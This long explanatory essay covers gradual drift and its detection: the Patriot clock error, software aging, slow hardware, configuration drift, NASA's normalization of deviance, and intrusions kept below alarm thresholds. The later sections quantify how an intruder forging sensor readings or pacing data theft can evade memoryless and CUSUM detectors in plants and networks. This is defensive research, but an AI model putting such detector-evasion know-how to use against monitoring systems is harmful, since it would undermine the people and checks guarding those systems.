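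Sometimes a forecast needs only one reading and a starting time. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. The computer counted the tenths of a second since it was last switched on and converted the count into a number with 24-bit precision, losing about a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth. It used the result to predict where a missile would appear next, and the radar looked only in the area around that point, called the *range gate*.

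| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Two weeks before the attack, the Army office responsible for the Patriot received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after 8 hours. Officials there told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. The shift is proportional to running time, so 20% after 8 hours implies 50% after 20 hours. According to GAO, the Army didn't use the data to make this calculation. Officials assumed that nobody ran the batteries that long, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours at the time of the attack, and the corrected software arrived the next day.

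The Patriot computer's clock recorded the hours since the last start, so a check without memory could have compared them with a limit of, say, 8 hours and signaled the need for a reboot, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. But the Army needed recorded performance data to learn that such a limit was necessary. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared that these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and the resulting data revealed the shift.

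Uninterrupted running caused this fault, so a process that never stops would not have fixed it. The Patriot's designers expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place, and a series of short runs would have kept the error small.

### Restarts that cure a fault and hide it

Many programs get worse the longer they run, which engineers call *software aging*. A program may fail to release memory it no longer needs, leave files locked or accumulate rounding errors. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed deliberately stopping a program and immediately restarting it from a clean state, preferably when it is least busy. They worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, where engineers used the method on a system that collected telephone billing data. Grottke, Li and colleagues (2006) point out in *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server* that an administrator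 can schedule these restarts, unlike crashes, for the middle of the night.

Huang and colleagues also derived the conditions under which restarts are worthwhile. In a simplified version, a nightly restart takes the program down for one minute and prevents every crash, while a crash takes it down for two hours. The restarts then reduce total downtime if the program would otherwise crash more often than once in 120 days. This form of maintenance limits the length of each run and needs no record or inspection.

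A restart also removes the evidence that something is wrong. Suppose a program has 12 GB of spare memory and loses 2.4 GB between nightly restarts, and small code changes then increase the loss by 5% a week. A check just after each restart always finds normal memory use. In about week 33, the program runs out of memory before the nightly restart and crashes. A check just before each restart, with a limit of 8 GB on lost memory, would have raised an alarm about eight weeks earlier, even if it kept no record of past results. If checks can only run after a restart, something has to record the memory use before it.

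Recent experiments suggest that software aging is common in programs that AI systems write. Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, had large language models (LLMs) write web services in three programming languages. The services passed their functional tests and then ran under load for 48 hours. Memory use rose significantly in most of them, while results for response times and throughput were mixed. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025), an earlier study, found signs of aging in all four applications it tested. Santos and colleagues also found comparable or stronger trends in similar programs written by human developers.

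The software that runs LLMs also ages. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran six deployments of such software for 36 hours each. Response times and throughput stayed almost flat, so a user would have noticed nothing, but the processes' private memory grew in all six. In the three main deployments it grew by 1.8, 31 and 157 KB an hour. At those rates, 30 days would add about 1, 22 and 110 MB.

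Cotroneo and Cukic looked for such small trends with the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of measurements and counts how often the later one is higher. They estimated the rate as the median of the slopes between all pairs. Both methods need the whole series of measurements, while the CUSUM needs only one stored number. Measurements taken five seconds apart are almost identical, so Cotroneo and Cukic also had to correct for this correlation. With a correlation of 0.99 between neighbours, the roughly 26,000 measurements in a run carry about as much information as 130 independent ones.

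At 157 KB an hour, a process would take about nine months to use up one extra gigabyte, and operators normally restart their software well before that. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 33 to 228 KB an hour, so the time could be anywhere from six months to more than three and a half years. The measurements come from laboratory runs under artificial load, and a day and a half is too short to show whether the growth stays linear.

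### Exposure, and faults that come and go

Measuring a crack shows how much it has grown, but some harm depends on total past exposure, which a current reading doesn't show. Suppose a radiation meter in a workshop reads 0.02 millisieverts an hour and is set to sound an alarm at 0.1. The alarm never sounds, but someone who works there for 2,000 hours a year receives 40 millisieverts, twice the average yearly limit that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for workers.

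Metal fatigue works in a similar way before any crack appears. Engineers often estimate it with Miner's rule, which adds up the fractions of a part's life that different loads have used. If a bracket can survive N₁ cycles of a small load alone or N₂ cycles of a large load alone, it should fail when n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ reaches 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the cycles of each load so far. A bracket that can survive 1,000,000 small cycles or 10,000 large ones would fail after about 500,000 small and 5,000 large ones, even though no single load exceeded its strength.

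Designers can track accumulated exposure by building a counter into the system. For example, a film badge darkens as the radiation dose adds up, and airlines retire certain jet-engine parts after a fixed number of flights. A memoryless check can then compare the total with a limit, as it does with the size of a crack. This works only if someone foresaw which exposure would matter.

*Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collects 114 reports of hardware that kept working but became much slower than it should be. The reports came from engineers at 14 companies, universities and national laboratories. In one case, a clogged air filter overheated a network switch, which began to lose 10% of its data packets. Cleaning the filter restored normal speed only temporarily, probably because the heat had already damaged the switch. Damage to solid-state drives can also go unnoticed.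 A drive that offers 1 TB of storage may contain 1.5 TB, with the extra 0.5 TB held in reserve. As its chips fail, the reserve shrinks and the drive slows down, but the capacity shown to the operating system remains 1 TB.

Other faults disappear between checks. Gunawi and colleagues break down 112 cases by hardware type. In 61 of them the slowdown was permanent, so any later check could find it. In 19 cases performance fell and recovered, and in 18 the device occasionally stopped or rebooted itself. Some machines, for instance, slowed down only while their neighbours ran programs that used a lot of power, and the operators needed months to work out why. The reboots were the hardest to diagnose because they usually left no log of their cause.

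If a fault is present a tenth of the time, ten checks at random moments have a 65% chance of catching it. Catching it once may not be enough, because one slow reading could be due to a busy moment. In one of the reports, a storage system automatically removed disks when their status was "bad" and added them back when it became "good". Some disks were removed and added back repeatedly, which disrupted customers' virtual machines. Each decision was correct given the disk's current status. Counting how often each disk had been removed would have been enough to keep the bad ones out.

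Removing hardware for testing can also make the fault disappear. Some disks ran at 100 KB a second in their racks, where faulty fans shook them, and at 100 MB a second when engineers tested them in an office. Such difficulties partly explain why detection took so long. Operators found and isolated 1% of the faults within minutes, 10% in hours, 11% in days, 18% in weeks and 23% in months, while the time for the other 37% is unknown. These figures probably overstate the typical delay, since the engineers reported incidents they remembered because they were severe, but the study also leaves out every slow device that nobody noticed.

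### Slowdowns with no agreed limit

A beam becomes unsafe when a crack reaches a certain length, but there is no comparable limit for a slow disk, because its response time depends on its model and current workload. One operator in the study by Gunawi and colleagues avoided false alarms by setting the limit at 10,000 times the normal response time. Healthy requests took 10 to 20 milliseconds, so the alarm came at 100 to 200 seconds. That limit catches a disk that has nearly stopped but misses one that takes five times as long as normal.

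The Chinese cloud provider Alibaba tried fixed limits before it developed its Perseus system. In *Perseus*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe a healthy drive that passed a response-time limit of 45 microseconds three times within about ten minutes because it was busy. Perseus accounts for this by learning how response time normally rises with workload for each group of drives in the same machine. It then looks for periods of at least five minutes when a drive is slower than the normal range for its workload. Each day it gives the drive points for how long and how severely it was slow, and recommends an inspection if the points over the last 15 days pass a threshold.

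Perseus monitored about 248,000 drives for ten months and found 304 slow ones. Isolating them cut the 99.99th-percentile write time by 48%. Lu and colleagues also compared several methods on 15 days of data from about 41,000 drives, including 315 known to be slow.

| Method | Slow drives found | Flagged drives that were really slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit set by engineers | 2% | 100% |
| Best statistical limit | 52% | 100% |
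| Comparison with the median drive in the same machine | 57% | 98% |
| Perseus | 100% | 99% |

The perfect result for Perseus is less well supported than the poor result for fixed limits. Perseus itself had found 304 of the 315 drives, so the test could reveal little about what Perseus misses. Software scheduling errors in three clusters had slowed 252 of the drives. Without those clusters, the fixed limit found 9% of the remaining drives and the statistical limit found 71%.

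*IASO* (2019), an earlier detection system, ran on 39,000 machines for more than a year and a half and relied mainly on counts of timed-out requests. Lu and colleagues adapted it and found only 24% of the slow drives, but they had replaced the timeouts with other signals, so their result is weak evidence about the original.

Lu and colleagues also varied how many days of points the system used, which gives a rough measure of what the record contributes. With one day, which makes the check memoryless, a version of Perseus with a single strict limit found 95% of the slow drives, and 81% of the drives it flagged were slow. With three days, it found 94% of the slow drives, and 96% of its alarms were correct. Fifteen days raised the share of correct alarms to 99%. So most of the gain over a fixed limit came from allowing for workload and comparing similar drives. The record mainly removed false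 alarms, and three days were enough for most of that. Without scoring, flagging every drive with one slow stretch could produce 6,000 suspects on a bad day.

Comparing drives with their neighbours can also miss the failure of a component that all the drives in a machine share, because the drives all slow down together. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Perseus may then find nothing abnormal, since the slow drives themselves determine what counts as normal. A record of the machine's own response times from a month earlier would show the slowdown.

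## Configuration drift and the choice of reference

Engineers have to estimate how fast a healthy disk should be, but for many computer settings somebody has written down the correct value. Organisations with many servers often describe their machines, networks and permissions in files, which a tool such as Terraform reads before changing the real systems to match. Engineers call this practice *infrastructure as code* and the contents of the files the *declared state*. *Configuration drift* occurs when a running system's settings diverge from its declared state.

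Some drift is present from the start. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes bugs that occur while a tool is setting up (*provisioning*) a system. A virtual machine may start without its firewall rules, or only some services may receive the permissions they need, and the tool may report no error. Other drift comes later, from manual fixes, emergency changes and programs that automatically add capacity when traffic rises.

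Engineers usually have a good reason for changing a system without changing its configuration files. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at a major cloud provider about such changes for *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*. During an outage, engineers use whatever tool is fastest. When tuning performance, they try one value after another, which is easier from a dashboard than by editing and deploying code each time. When looking for a bug, they turn on extra logging. The system drifts from the files when nobody copies the change into them afterwards.

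### Checking a system against its declaration

Suppose the declaration for the web server covers 200 settings. One logs users out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and another allows administrators to log in only from the office. A checking program reads the declared values and the server's actual values, lists the differences and exits.

If engineers change a different setting every month for a year and declare none of the changes, a program that first compares the settings with the declared configuration in December finds all twelve. It needs no record of earlier checks, because a changed setting stays changed until someone corrects it. Most settings also have no noise, so the program can raise an alarm at any difference, however small.

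The declaration is a *fixed reference*, a standard for comparison that stays the same from check to check. Like the 1% limit in the morning program, it is not a record. Terraform does keep one record, a file that lists the resources it has created. It needs this file because a cloud has no central list of everything running in it, and Terraform has to identify a machine before it can look up the machine's settings. It then compares those settings with the declaration.

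The comparison shows what has changed but not why. NIST, the US standards institute, gives its official advice in *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011), which recommends asking who made each change, whether it happened in a scheduled maintenance window and whether it matches an approved request. Answering those questions requires logs and request forms. The comparison also misses a setting that someone changes and then restores between two checks, so the guide also recommends searching audit logs.

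NIST calls the declared state the *baseline configuration*, a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that they can change only through a defined procedure. Someone requests the change, an analyst examines its effect on security, a board approves it, and staff test it and verify the result. In an emergency, staff can act first, and the board reviews the change as soon as practical.

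Official advice also calls for "continuous monitoring". In *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues (2011) define "continuous" as often enough to support decisions about risk, and add that data collection, "no matter how frequent, is performed at discrete intervals". A series of bounded checks meets this definition if the intervals are short enough for the risk. A 2002 US law required federal agencies to assess their security controls at least once a year.

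### A reference that moves

Suppose instead that nobody has declared the logout time. At each check, the program saves the value it finds, and it raises an alarm at the next check if the value has changed by more than 5%. The saved value is a *rolling reference*, a standard that the program updates from recent observations. If the logout time rises by 4% between consecutive checks, the results are as follows.

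| Check | Logout time (minutes) | Change since the last check | Difference from the original 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 32.4 | 4% | 8% |
| 6 | 38.0 | 4% | 27% |
| 12 | 48.0 | 4% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.8 | 4% | 103% |

The rolling check, which compares each value with the previous one, passes every time, although the value has doubled after 18 checks. A check with the same 5% tolerance and a fixed reference of 30 minutes would have raised an alarm at the second check. Yet the rolling check has to remember the previous value, while the fixed-reference check keeps nothing from earlier runs.

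Tightening the tolerance of a rolling check slows undetected drift but doesn't stop it. With a limit of 2.5%, a value that rises 2% between checks doubles after 36 checks without raising an alarm. Checking more often helps a CUSUM detect drift sooner, but it makes a rolling check less effective because the value changes less between checks. If the logout time doubles smoothly over a year, it rises 5.9% in a month, so a monthly check raises an alarm the first time it runs. The rise is only 1.3% in a week and 0.2% in a day, so weekly and daily checks never raise one.

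Comparing with an average of recent values has the same weakness. If a measurement rises by d at each check and the reference is the average of the previous n measurements, the measurement stays above the reference by

d(n + 1)/2.

The server's fault raises the number of failed requests by 50 each day, so the gap between a day's count and the average of the previous seven days stays at 200. If the noise stays the same, an alarm is no more likely on day 300 of the fault, when about 17,000 requests fail, than on day 10.

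People use rolling references because the right value of many measurements changes over time. If a server's traffic doubles every year, a limit based on the traffic of two years ago would cause an alarm every day. A program can use both a rolling and a fixed reference, for example by allowing a change of 5% since the last check and 20% from the original value, which would stop the drifting logout time at the fifth check. Somebody then has to decide when the original value is out of date, and they should not rely only on recent measurements, which an intruder may have shifted on purpose.

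### Where a fixed reference falls short

The program that compared 200 settings could find every difference because the declaration covered everything that changed, but real declarations have gaps. Yang and colleagues explain that Terraform can detect a change to a machine it manages but cannot discover a machine or network that someone created with another tool. If an engineer adds two virtual machines through the provider's website, Terraform's comparison still finds no difference. Saving the results of every earlier comparison would not help, because the declaration does not cover the new machines and so none of those comparisons included them.

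As a remedy, the current text of NIST's catalogue of security controls requires an inventory of all components within the system. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* reproduces this text for cloud services used by the US government. Staff can scan the network for anything not in the inventory. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a firewall that a technician installs for a test and forgets to remove, leaving a possible way in for intruders.

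Yang and colleagues point out, however, that scanning a whole cloud takes constant requests across every region and resource type, and may exceed the provider's request limit. They instead use the provider's audit log, which lists every change regardless of the tool that made it. So a record can sometimes make up for poor coverage, though a complete scan would find the two machines without a record.

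Approved exceptions cause a different problem. A secure setting may stop an older program from working, so the organisation documents and approves a deviation. Under the NIST guide, approved deviations become part of the baseline, so later checks no longer flag them. Suppose a board approves five exceptions a month and judges each to carry a 1% chance of letting an intruder in. After a year there are 60. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one lets an intruder in is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%. The board might well have refused that risk if someone had presented it all at once.

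The organisation already has a list of its exceptions, but it has no standard for the total. The board could limit the number of exceptions or give each one an expiry date. A check without memory can enforce either rule by reading the current list and today's date. It can also compare the server with the original secure settings, before any exceptions were made, and report how much they differ.

People can also remove a difference by changing the declaration. Johnson and colleagues list this as one possible response to a discrepancy, and it is often the right one, for instance when a technician has installed an approved patch but forgotten to update the baseline. Yang and colleagues use AI agents to write such changes into the declaration automatically, and they assume that the engineers' changes are valid. But if nobody checks whether each new value is good, the declaration becomes a rolling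 reference. For example, if the logout time rises from 30 minutes to 31.2 and someone updates the file, the next rise is measured from 31.2.

In this case the check does lack memory. The organisation may well have the old values, since NIST advises keeping earlier baselines for investigations, audits and rollback. CSF Tools' *CM-3*, which reproduces another NIST control, also requires the organisation to retain records of changes for a period it chooses. But routine monitoring compares the system with the current baseline. Catching the drift requires a second check, perhaps once a year, that compares the current declaration with last year's. Alternatively, a fixed outer limit needs no old versions. If a separate policy forbids logout times above 45 minutes, and the people who update the declaration cannot change that policy, the drift has to stop at the eleventh step.

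The hardest changes to judge are those that are safe on their own but unsafe together. For example, one team might let the office's wireless network reach the server's administration page, while another opens the wireless network to visitors. Both teams follow the rules and declare their changes, but any visitor can now reach the administration page.

The current settings already contain the whole problem, so a history of the two changes would add nothing. The check needs a standard that applies to the result rather than to each setting, such as "no visitor can reach the administration page". It may also need wider coverage if the teams keep separate declarations. Listing the dangerous combinations in advance is impractical, because 200 settings form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. It is easier to test the result directly by having a program connect to the visitors' network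 and try to open the page. This would reveal the problem whichever combination of settings caused it.

NIST's main protection against such combinations is to analyze each change before it is made. Johnson and colleagues tell analysts to consider how a change will affect existing security controls and other systems that depend on the changed part. An analyst reviewing the second team's request could notice the danger without knowing when the first team made its change, but would have to know that the administration page is open to the wireless network.

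### Normalization of deviance

Organisations can drift from their own standards in much the same way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber seals called O-rings should have kept closed. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights. According to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, a second O-ring held each time, and NASA waived the requirements for the seals so that the shuttle could keep flying.

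Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*. In *System Effects*, she describes how a decision to fly with a flaw, followed by a safe return, set a precedent for the next decision. The warnings were also hard to interpret. A flight with damage might be followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some damage was worse than any they had accepted before, but the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. In practice, NASA had replaced a fixed reference, the original requirements, with a rolling one, the damage on flights that had returned safely.

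Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and its history, and that they disagreed with later critics only about what it meant. On this account, the agency did not lack memory. The history made its decisions worse, because people counted each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch, but that record was weak evidence of a low risk. If each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen 29% of the time, and even a risk as high as 12% per flight could not be ruled out with the usual 95% confidence.

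Someone who did not know the history might have judged the erosion more severely. Vaughan describes newcomers whose "fresh eyes" see a practice as deviant, but who go along with it once they learn the reasoning. A memoryless check against the original requirements would have failed the O-rings every time. NASA had an outside safety panel, but it inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had classified it as serious.

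The presidential commission that investigated the accident in 1986 put more of the blame on missing information and individual managers. According to Vaughan's summary of its report, managers had not passed problems up to their superiors and nobody had carefully analysed the flight history, so the data for judging the risk were not available on the eve of the launch. The system for tracking anomalies contained no record of waivers. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers warned about the low temperatures before the launch but lacked enough data to persuade the managers. If the commission was right, a better record might have prevented the accident.

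After the 1986 Challenger accident, NASA set up data systems that recorded all anomalies and tracked them over time. Yet in 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to accept it much as it had accepted O-ring erosion before Challenger. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found nearly the same organisational causes as in the first.

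Columbia suggests that a record is not enough, but it is a poor test of this. Budget cuts had weakened trend analysis by then, so NASA may no longer have been using its record properly. The board's agreement with Vaughan is also only partly independent support, since she worked on its staff and it compared its evidence with her earlier research. Both investigations began with a disaster and worked backwards. Vaughan notes that every mission had anomalies on many parts, and that NASA did stop flights to repair obvious dangers such as a cracked fuel duct. Two accidents cannot show how often an accepted anomaly turns out to be harmless. Vaughan also warns that hindsight draws attention away from the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented.

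The sociologist Charles Perrow made a different objection, that Vaughan's explanation substitutes culture for power. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against it, and their managers overruled them. A longer record or a stricter standard doesn't help much if the people who apply it can't stop the launch.

NASA formally approved every flight with damaged seals, but drift can also happen without any approval. Scott Snook, then a US Army officer, studied such a case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The written orders required fighters to sweep the area before any other aircraft entered, but the helicopter crews had long been flying in first. They were also using a radio frequency and an identification code that the fighter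 pilots did not expect there.

Snook called the process *practical drift*, in which each unit's practice slowly moves away from the written procedures. The operation had run for about three years, and each unit had adapted the rules to its own work, which caused no trouble as long as the units had little to do with one another. This resembles the case of the two teams and the wireless network, except that here one habit openly broke a rule. An inspector with the written orders and one day's flight times could probably have spotted the violation without any history, but only by looking at the helicopters and the fighters together.

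Snook based his explanation on his reconstruction of a single accident. Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel have also pointed out that people depart from written procedures all the time, often in ways that make the work go better. An inspector who compared practice with the orders would therefore have found many harmless habits along with the dangerous one, and someone would still have had to decide in each case whether to change the habit or the rule.

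## Intrusions paced to stay below each check's threshold

Cracks grow at a rate set by physics, and the helicopter crews in Iraq flew at times set by habit, so an engineer can learn how fast such changes usually happen and choose a threshold and an inspection interval to match. But an intruder can choose how much to do at a time, how often, and from how many places. If the intruder knows the threshold, lowering it only makes them take a little less each time.

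A *low-and-slow intrusion* is hostile activity that an intruder keeps small, spreads out or makes look ordinary so that no single check flags it. If someone copies a few files every night for a year, a check can reveal this by adding up the files copied, which requires a record of earlier nights. A check without memory can still detect a thousand computers each trying two passwords on the same day, provided that it covers the whole network and adds up the attempts.

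Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. Many servers automatically block an address after several failed logins, and Haugsness concluded that the intruder was deliberately staying below that limit. The log as a whole left little doubt that the attempts were coordinated, because they went through possible usernames in order, starting at "aaa", and the addresses were almost perfectly synchronised.

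Adding up evidence over time doesn't help detect an intruder who logs in with a stolen password during its owner's working hours and reads only the files the owner would read. In the CUSUM terms used earlier, an action that is equally probable from the intruder and the owner has a log-likelihood ratio of log 1, which is 0, so a thousand such actions also add up to 0. Few intruders match the owner this closely, since most want to do something the owner doesn't. But the defender has to measure that difference before a record of it can help.

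### How much a threshold lets through

Suppose a company checks each of its computers once a day and raises an alarm if one has sent 10 MB more than usual to outside addresses. If someone investigates every alarm, an undetected intruder can take at most 10 MB a day from a computer, or 1 GB in 100 days. In general, if a is the allowance per check,

undetected harm ≤ a × number of checks.

If each computer has its own allowance, the limit is also multiplied by the number of computers the intruder controls. Ten computers could send out 10 GB in the same 100 days.

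Checking more often can make this limit worse. Suppose the 10 MB allowance is 3σ for a day's traffic, and the noise is independent from hour to hour. The σ for an hour is then smaller by a factor of √24, or about 4.9, so a 3σ allowance for one hour is about 2 MB. Over 24 hours, these allowances add up to 49 MB, nearly five times the daily allowance. Hourly checks would catch a large theft sooner, but a patient intruder could take more data undetected. A single check on the total for 100 days would need an allowance of only 100 MB, but it would report only once in 100 days.

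A CUSUM gives much of the benefit of the longer period and can still raise an alarm on any day. With the settings used earlier, k = 0.5σ and h = 5σ, k is about 1.7 MB and h about 17 MB. Since each day adds its excess minus k to the total, an intruder who never sets off the alarm must satisfy

undetected harm ≤ k × number of checks + h.

| Days | Limit with a memoryless 3σ rule | Limit with the CUSUM |
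|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 MB | 18 MB |
| 10 | 100 MB | 33 MB |
| 100 | 1,000 MB | 183 MB |
| 1,000 | 10,000 MB | 1,683 MB |

These are worst cases, which assume that ordinary traffic averages out and that the intruder can see it and add exactly as much as will stay under the threshold. An intruder who added 1.7 MB every day regardless of ordinary traffic would trigger the CUSUM after about 38 days on average, because some days are already busy.

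In the long run the CUSUM cuts the limit on what an intruder can hide by a factor of six, but the limit still rises with every check. Setting k to zero would stop the rise, but random variation in healthy traffic would then eventually carry the total past any threshold, and the team would again get frequent false alarms. On the first day the CUSUM allows more than the memoryless rule does, which is another reason to run both.

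### When slowness is enough

A defender could accept all this and still argue that slowing an intruder down is itself a success. At 10 MB a day, a 50 GB customer database takes almost 14 years to copy. By then most of the data would be out of date, and the company would probably have replaced the computer several times.

Slowness also gives other defences time to work. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that something other than the traffic check ends the intrusion, such as a colleague noticing an odd file or a routine reinstallation wiping the machine. The intruder then lasts 100 days on average, and the expected loss is the daily allowance divided by that daily chance, or 10 MB / 0.01 = 1 GB. Halving the allowance or doubling the chance would halve the loss. The traffic check adds nothing to the 1%, because an intruder who stays under its threshold passes it every day.

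This reply fails when a small amount is enough to do the damage, as with a stolen password file. It also fails when nothing else is likely to end the intrusion, because at 10 MB a day the total loss then has no upper limit. In a physical plant, small errors can accumulate and burst a tank or ruin a filter within minutes.

### Forged readings in industrial plants

In industrial control, researchers can calculate or measure how much damage an undetected intruder does. A controller reads sensors and operates pumps and valves. A monitoring program predicts each reading from earlier readings and the controller's commands. The *residual* is the difference between the reading and the prediction. Both a memoryless rule and a CUSUM can use residuals as their measurements.

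*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares how the memoryless rule and the CUSUM perform against an intruder who forges sensor readings and knows everything about the plant and its alarms. For a single sensor, it expresses the residual in units of σ and squares it. The memoryless rule raises an alarm if this square exceeds a threshold α. The CUSUM uses an allowance b in place of k and raises an alarm if its total exceeds a threshold τ.

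An intruder who controls the sensor can replace its random noise with a constant error. Under the memoryless rule, this error can stay at √α forever. Under the CUSUM, the intruder can raise the sum to τ with one larger error at the start, but every later squared error must stay at or below b, so the steady error is at most √b. The memoryless rule therefore lets the intruder maintain an error √(α/b) times as large.

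With an ordinary 3σ threshold, α is 9. The square of a healthy residual averages 1, so b must be slightly above 1, or the CUSUM would reach its threshold with no intruder present. The largest steady error then falls from 3σ to about 1σ.

A smaller b needs a higher τ to keep false alarms down, and a higher τ allows a larger first error without raising an alarm. Murguia and Ruths calculated suitable thresholds for a plant with three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The figures in the table below are derived from those thresholds, with the errors combined over the three sensors and the CUSUM total starting at zero.

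| Rule | Largest first error | Largest steady error |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, α = 9.84 | 3.1σ | 3.1σ |
| CUSUM, b = 6, τ = 4.10 | 3.2σ | 2.4σ |
| CUSUM, b = 3.45, τ = 10.03 | 3.7σ | 1.9σ |
| CUSUM, b = 3.15, τ = 12.32 | 3.9σ | 1.8σ |

Murguia and Ruths used b = 6 in their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors. The intruder could distort the program's estimate of the reactor's state 1.28 times as much under the memoryless rule as under the CUSUM. This is far less than the threefold difference with one sensor, partly because b was twice its minimum and partly because the CUSUM's advantage shrinks as sensors are added. For two sensors and false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, the formula gives a ratio between 1.5 and 2.1, slightly below the "at least two times" they state.

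The CUSUM also requires the intruder to know more, an advantage the formula leaves out. To use all the room below τ, the intruder must know the running total when the attack begins. The plant never sends this total over its network, so the intruder would have to reconstruct it from every reading since the CUSUM started. Against the memoryless rule, the intruder needs only the threshold and the current prediction.

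Both limits apply only to plants that settle by themselves after a disturbance. In other plants, a hidden error of any size may make the program's estimate drift further and further from the truth.

### Tests on a water plant

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, ran a similar comparison on real equipment, a room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages. They first tried simple attacks. In one, a pump that adds acid to the water kept running while its status showed as off. The CUSUM detected this, but a memoryless rule with the same false-alarm probability did not. In another, forged readings made the water seem less acidic than it was, and both rules detected the attack.

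Such tests overstate how safe the plant is, because a real intruder who knew about the alarms would adapt. Urbina and colleagues therefore assumed an intruder who knows the prediction model, the rule and the threshold, and who always stays below that threshold. Such an intruder is by definition never detected, so they measured how far the intruder could push the plant in a given time, and compared rules with the same average time between false alarms.

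One target was a water tank whose controller closes the inlet when the sensor shows 0.8 m. The tank overflows at 1.1 m, so an intruder has to hide an error of 0.3 m to make it overflow. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. Under the memoryless rule, large amounts of water could spill unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. The CUSUM kept the error below 0.3 m even with 170 minutes between false alarms. The 170-minute figure is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal running, enough time for only about three false alarms.

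The CUSUM worked less well for acidity. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's filters and pipes, and Urbina and colleagues found that no version of the detector could keep the intruder from eventually pushing the pH that low. The intruder needed less than three minutes against the two weaker prediction models and more than five against the best one. All three used a CUSUM, so the extra time came from better predictions. Those few minutes are enough only if something else, such as an operator with a separate pH meter, would notice in time.

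Urbina and colleagues also replayed traffic from a working US water utility with more than 100 controllers, and simulated frequency control in a power grid. The CUSUM again restricted the intruder more, except in the grid simulation when thresholds were so low that false alarms came every few seconds. Yet the vast majority of methods in their survey of earlier research on attack detection used memoryless rules.

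Some signals in the water utility's data rise and fall together almost exactly. A model that predicted one of these signals partly from another reduced the error that an intruder could hide, as long as the intruder controlled only one of the two.

In the grid simulation, memory helped in the controller as well as in the detector. A basic controller reacts to the present error in the grid's frequency, while a *proportional-integral* controller also corrects for the sum of past errors. When the intruder interfered with the equipment that the controller operates, the basic controller left a lasting frequency error, but the proportional-integral controller brought the frequency back to normal. Its temporary error could be larger, however, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz in a power grid can cause irreparable damage. When the intruder forged the sensor readings, the memory made no difference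 in the long run because the controller was adding up false errors.

An intruder who controls every sensor and every pump can make the readings match the predictions exactly, whatever is happening in the plant. The residuals then contain only ordinary noise, so no amount of history will reveal the attack, and someone would have to look into the tank to detect it.

### Alarms and patterns that look normal

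The limits so far assume that someone acts on every alarm, but operators get used to a certain number of false ones. An intruder who never triggers an alarm could even arouse suspicion. With one reading a minute and a 1% false-alarm rate, a plant has about 14 false alarms a day, so a day without any would be very strange.

Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, analysed an intruder who causes alarms at exactly the usual rate to avoid detection. They found that under a memoryless rule, the forged error has no upper limit on the 1% of readings that raise an alarm, since a reading just above the threshold and one far above it raise the same alarm. Counting alarms would not expose this intruder, but a record of how large the readings that raised alarms were might.

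The CUSUM misses the steady 1σ error because the error's square equals the average square of ordinary noise. The error can still be detected because its sign stays constant, while ordinary noise changes sign. If a healthy sensor is equally likely to read above or below the prediction, the chance that 20 readings in a row fall on the same side is about one in 524,000.

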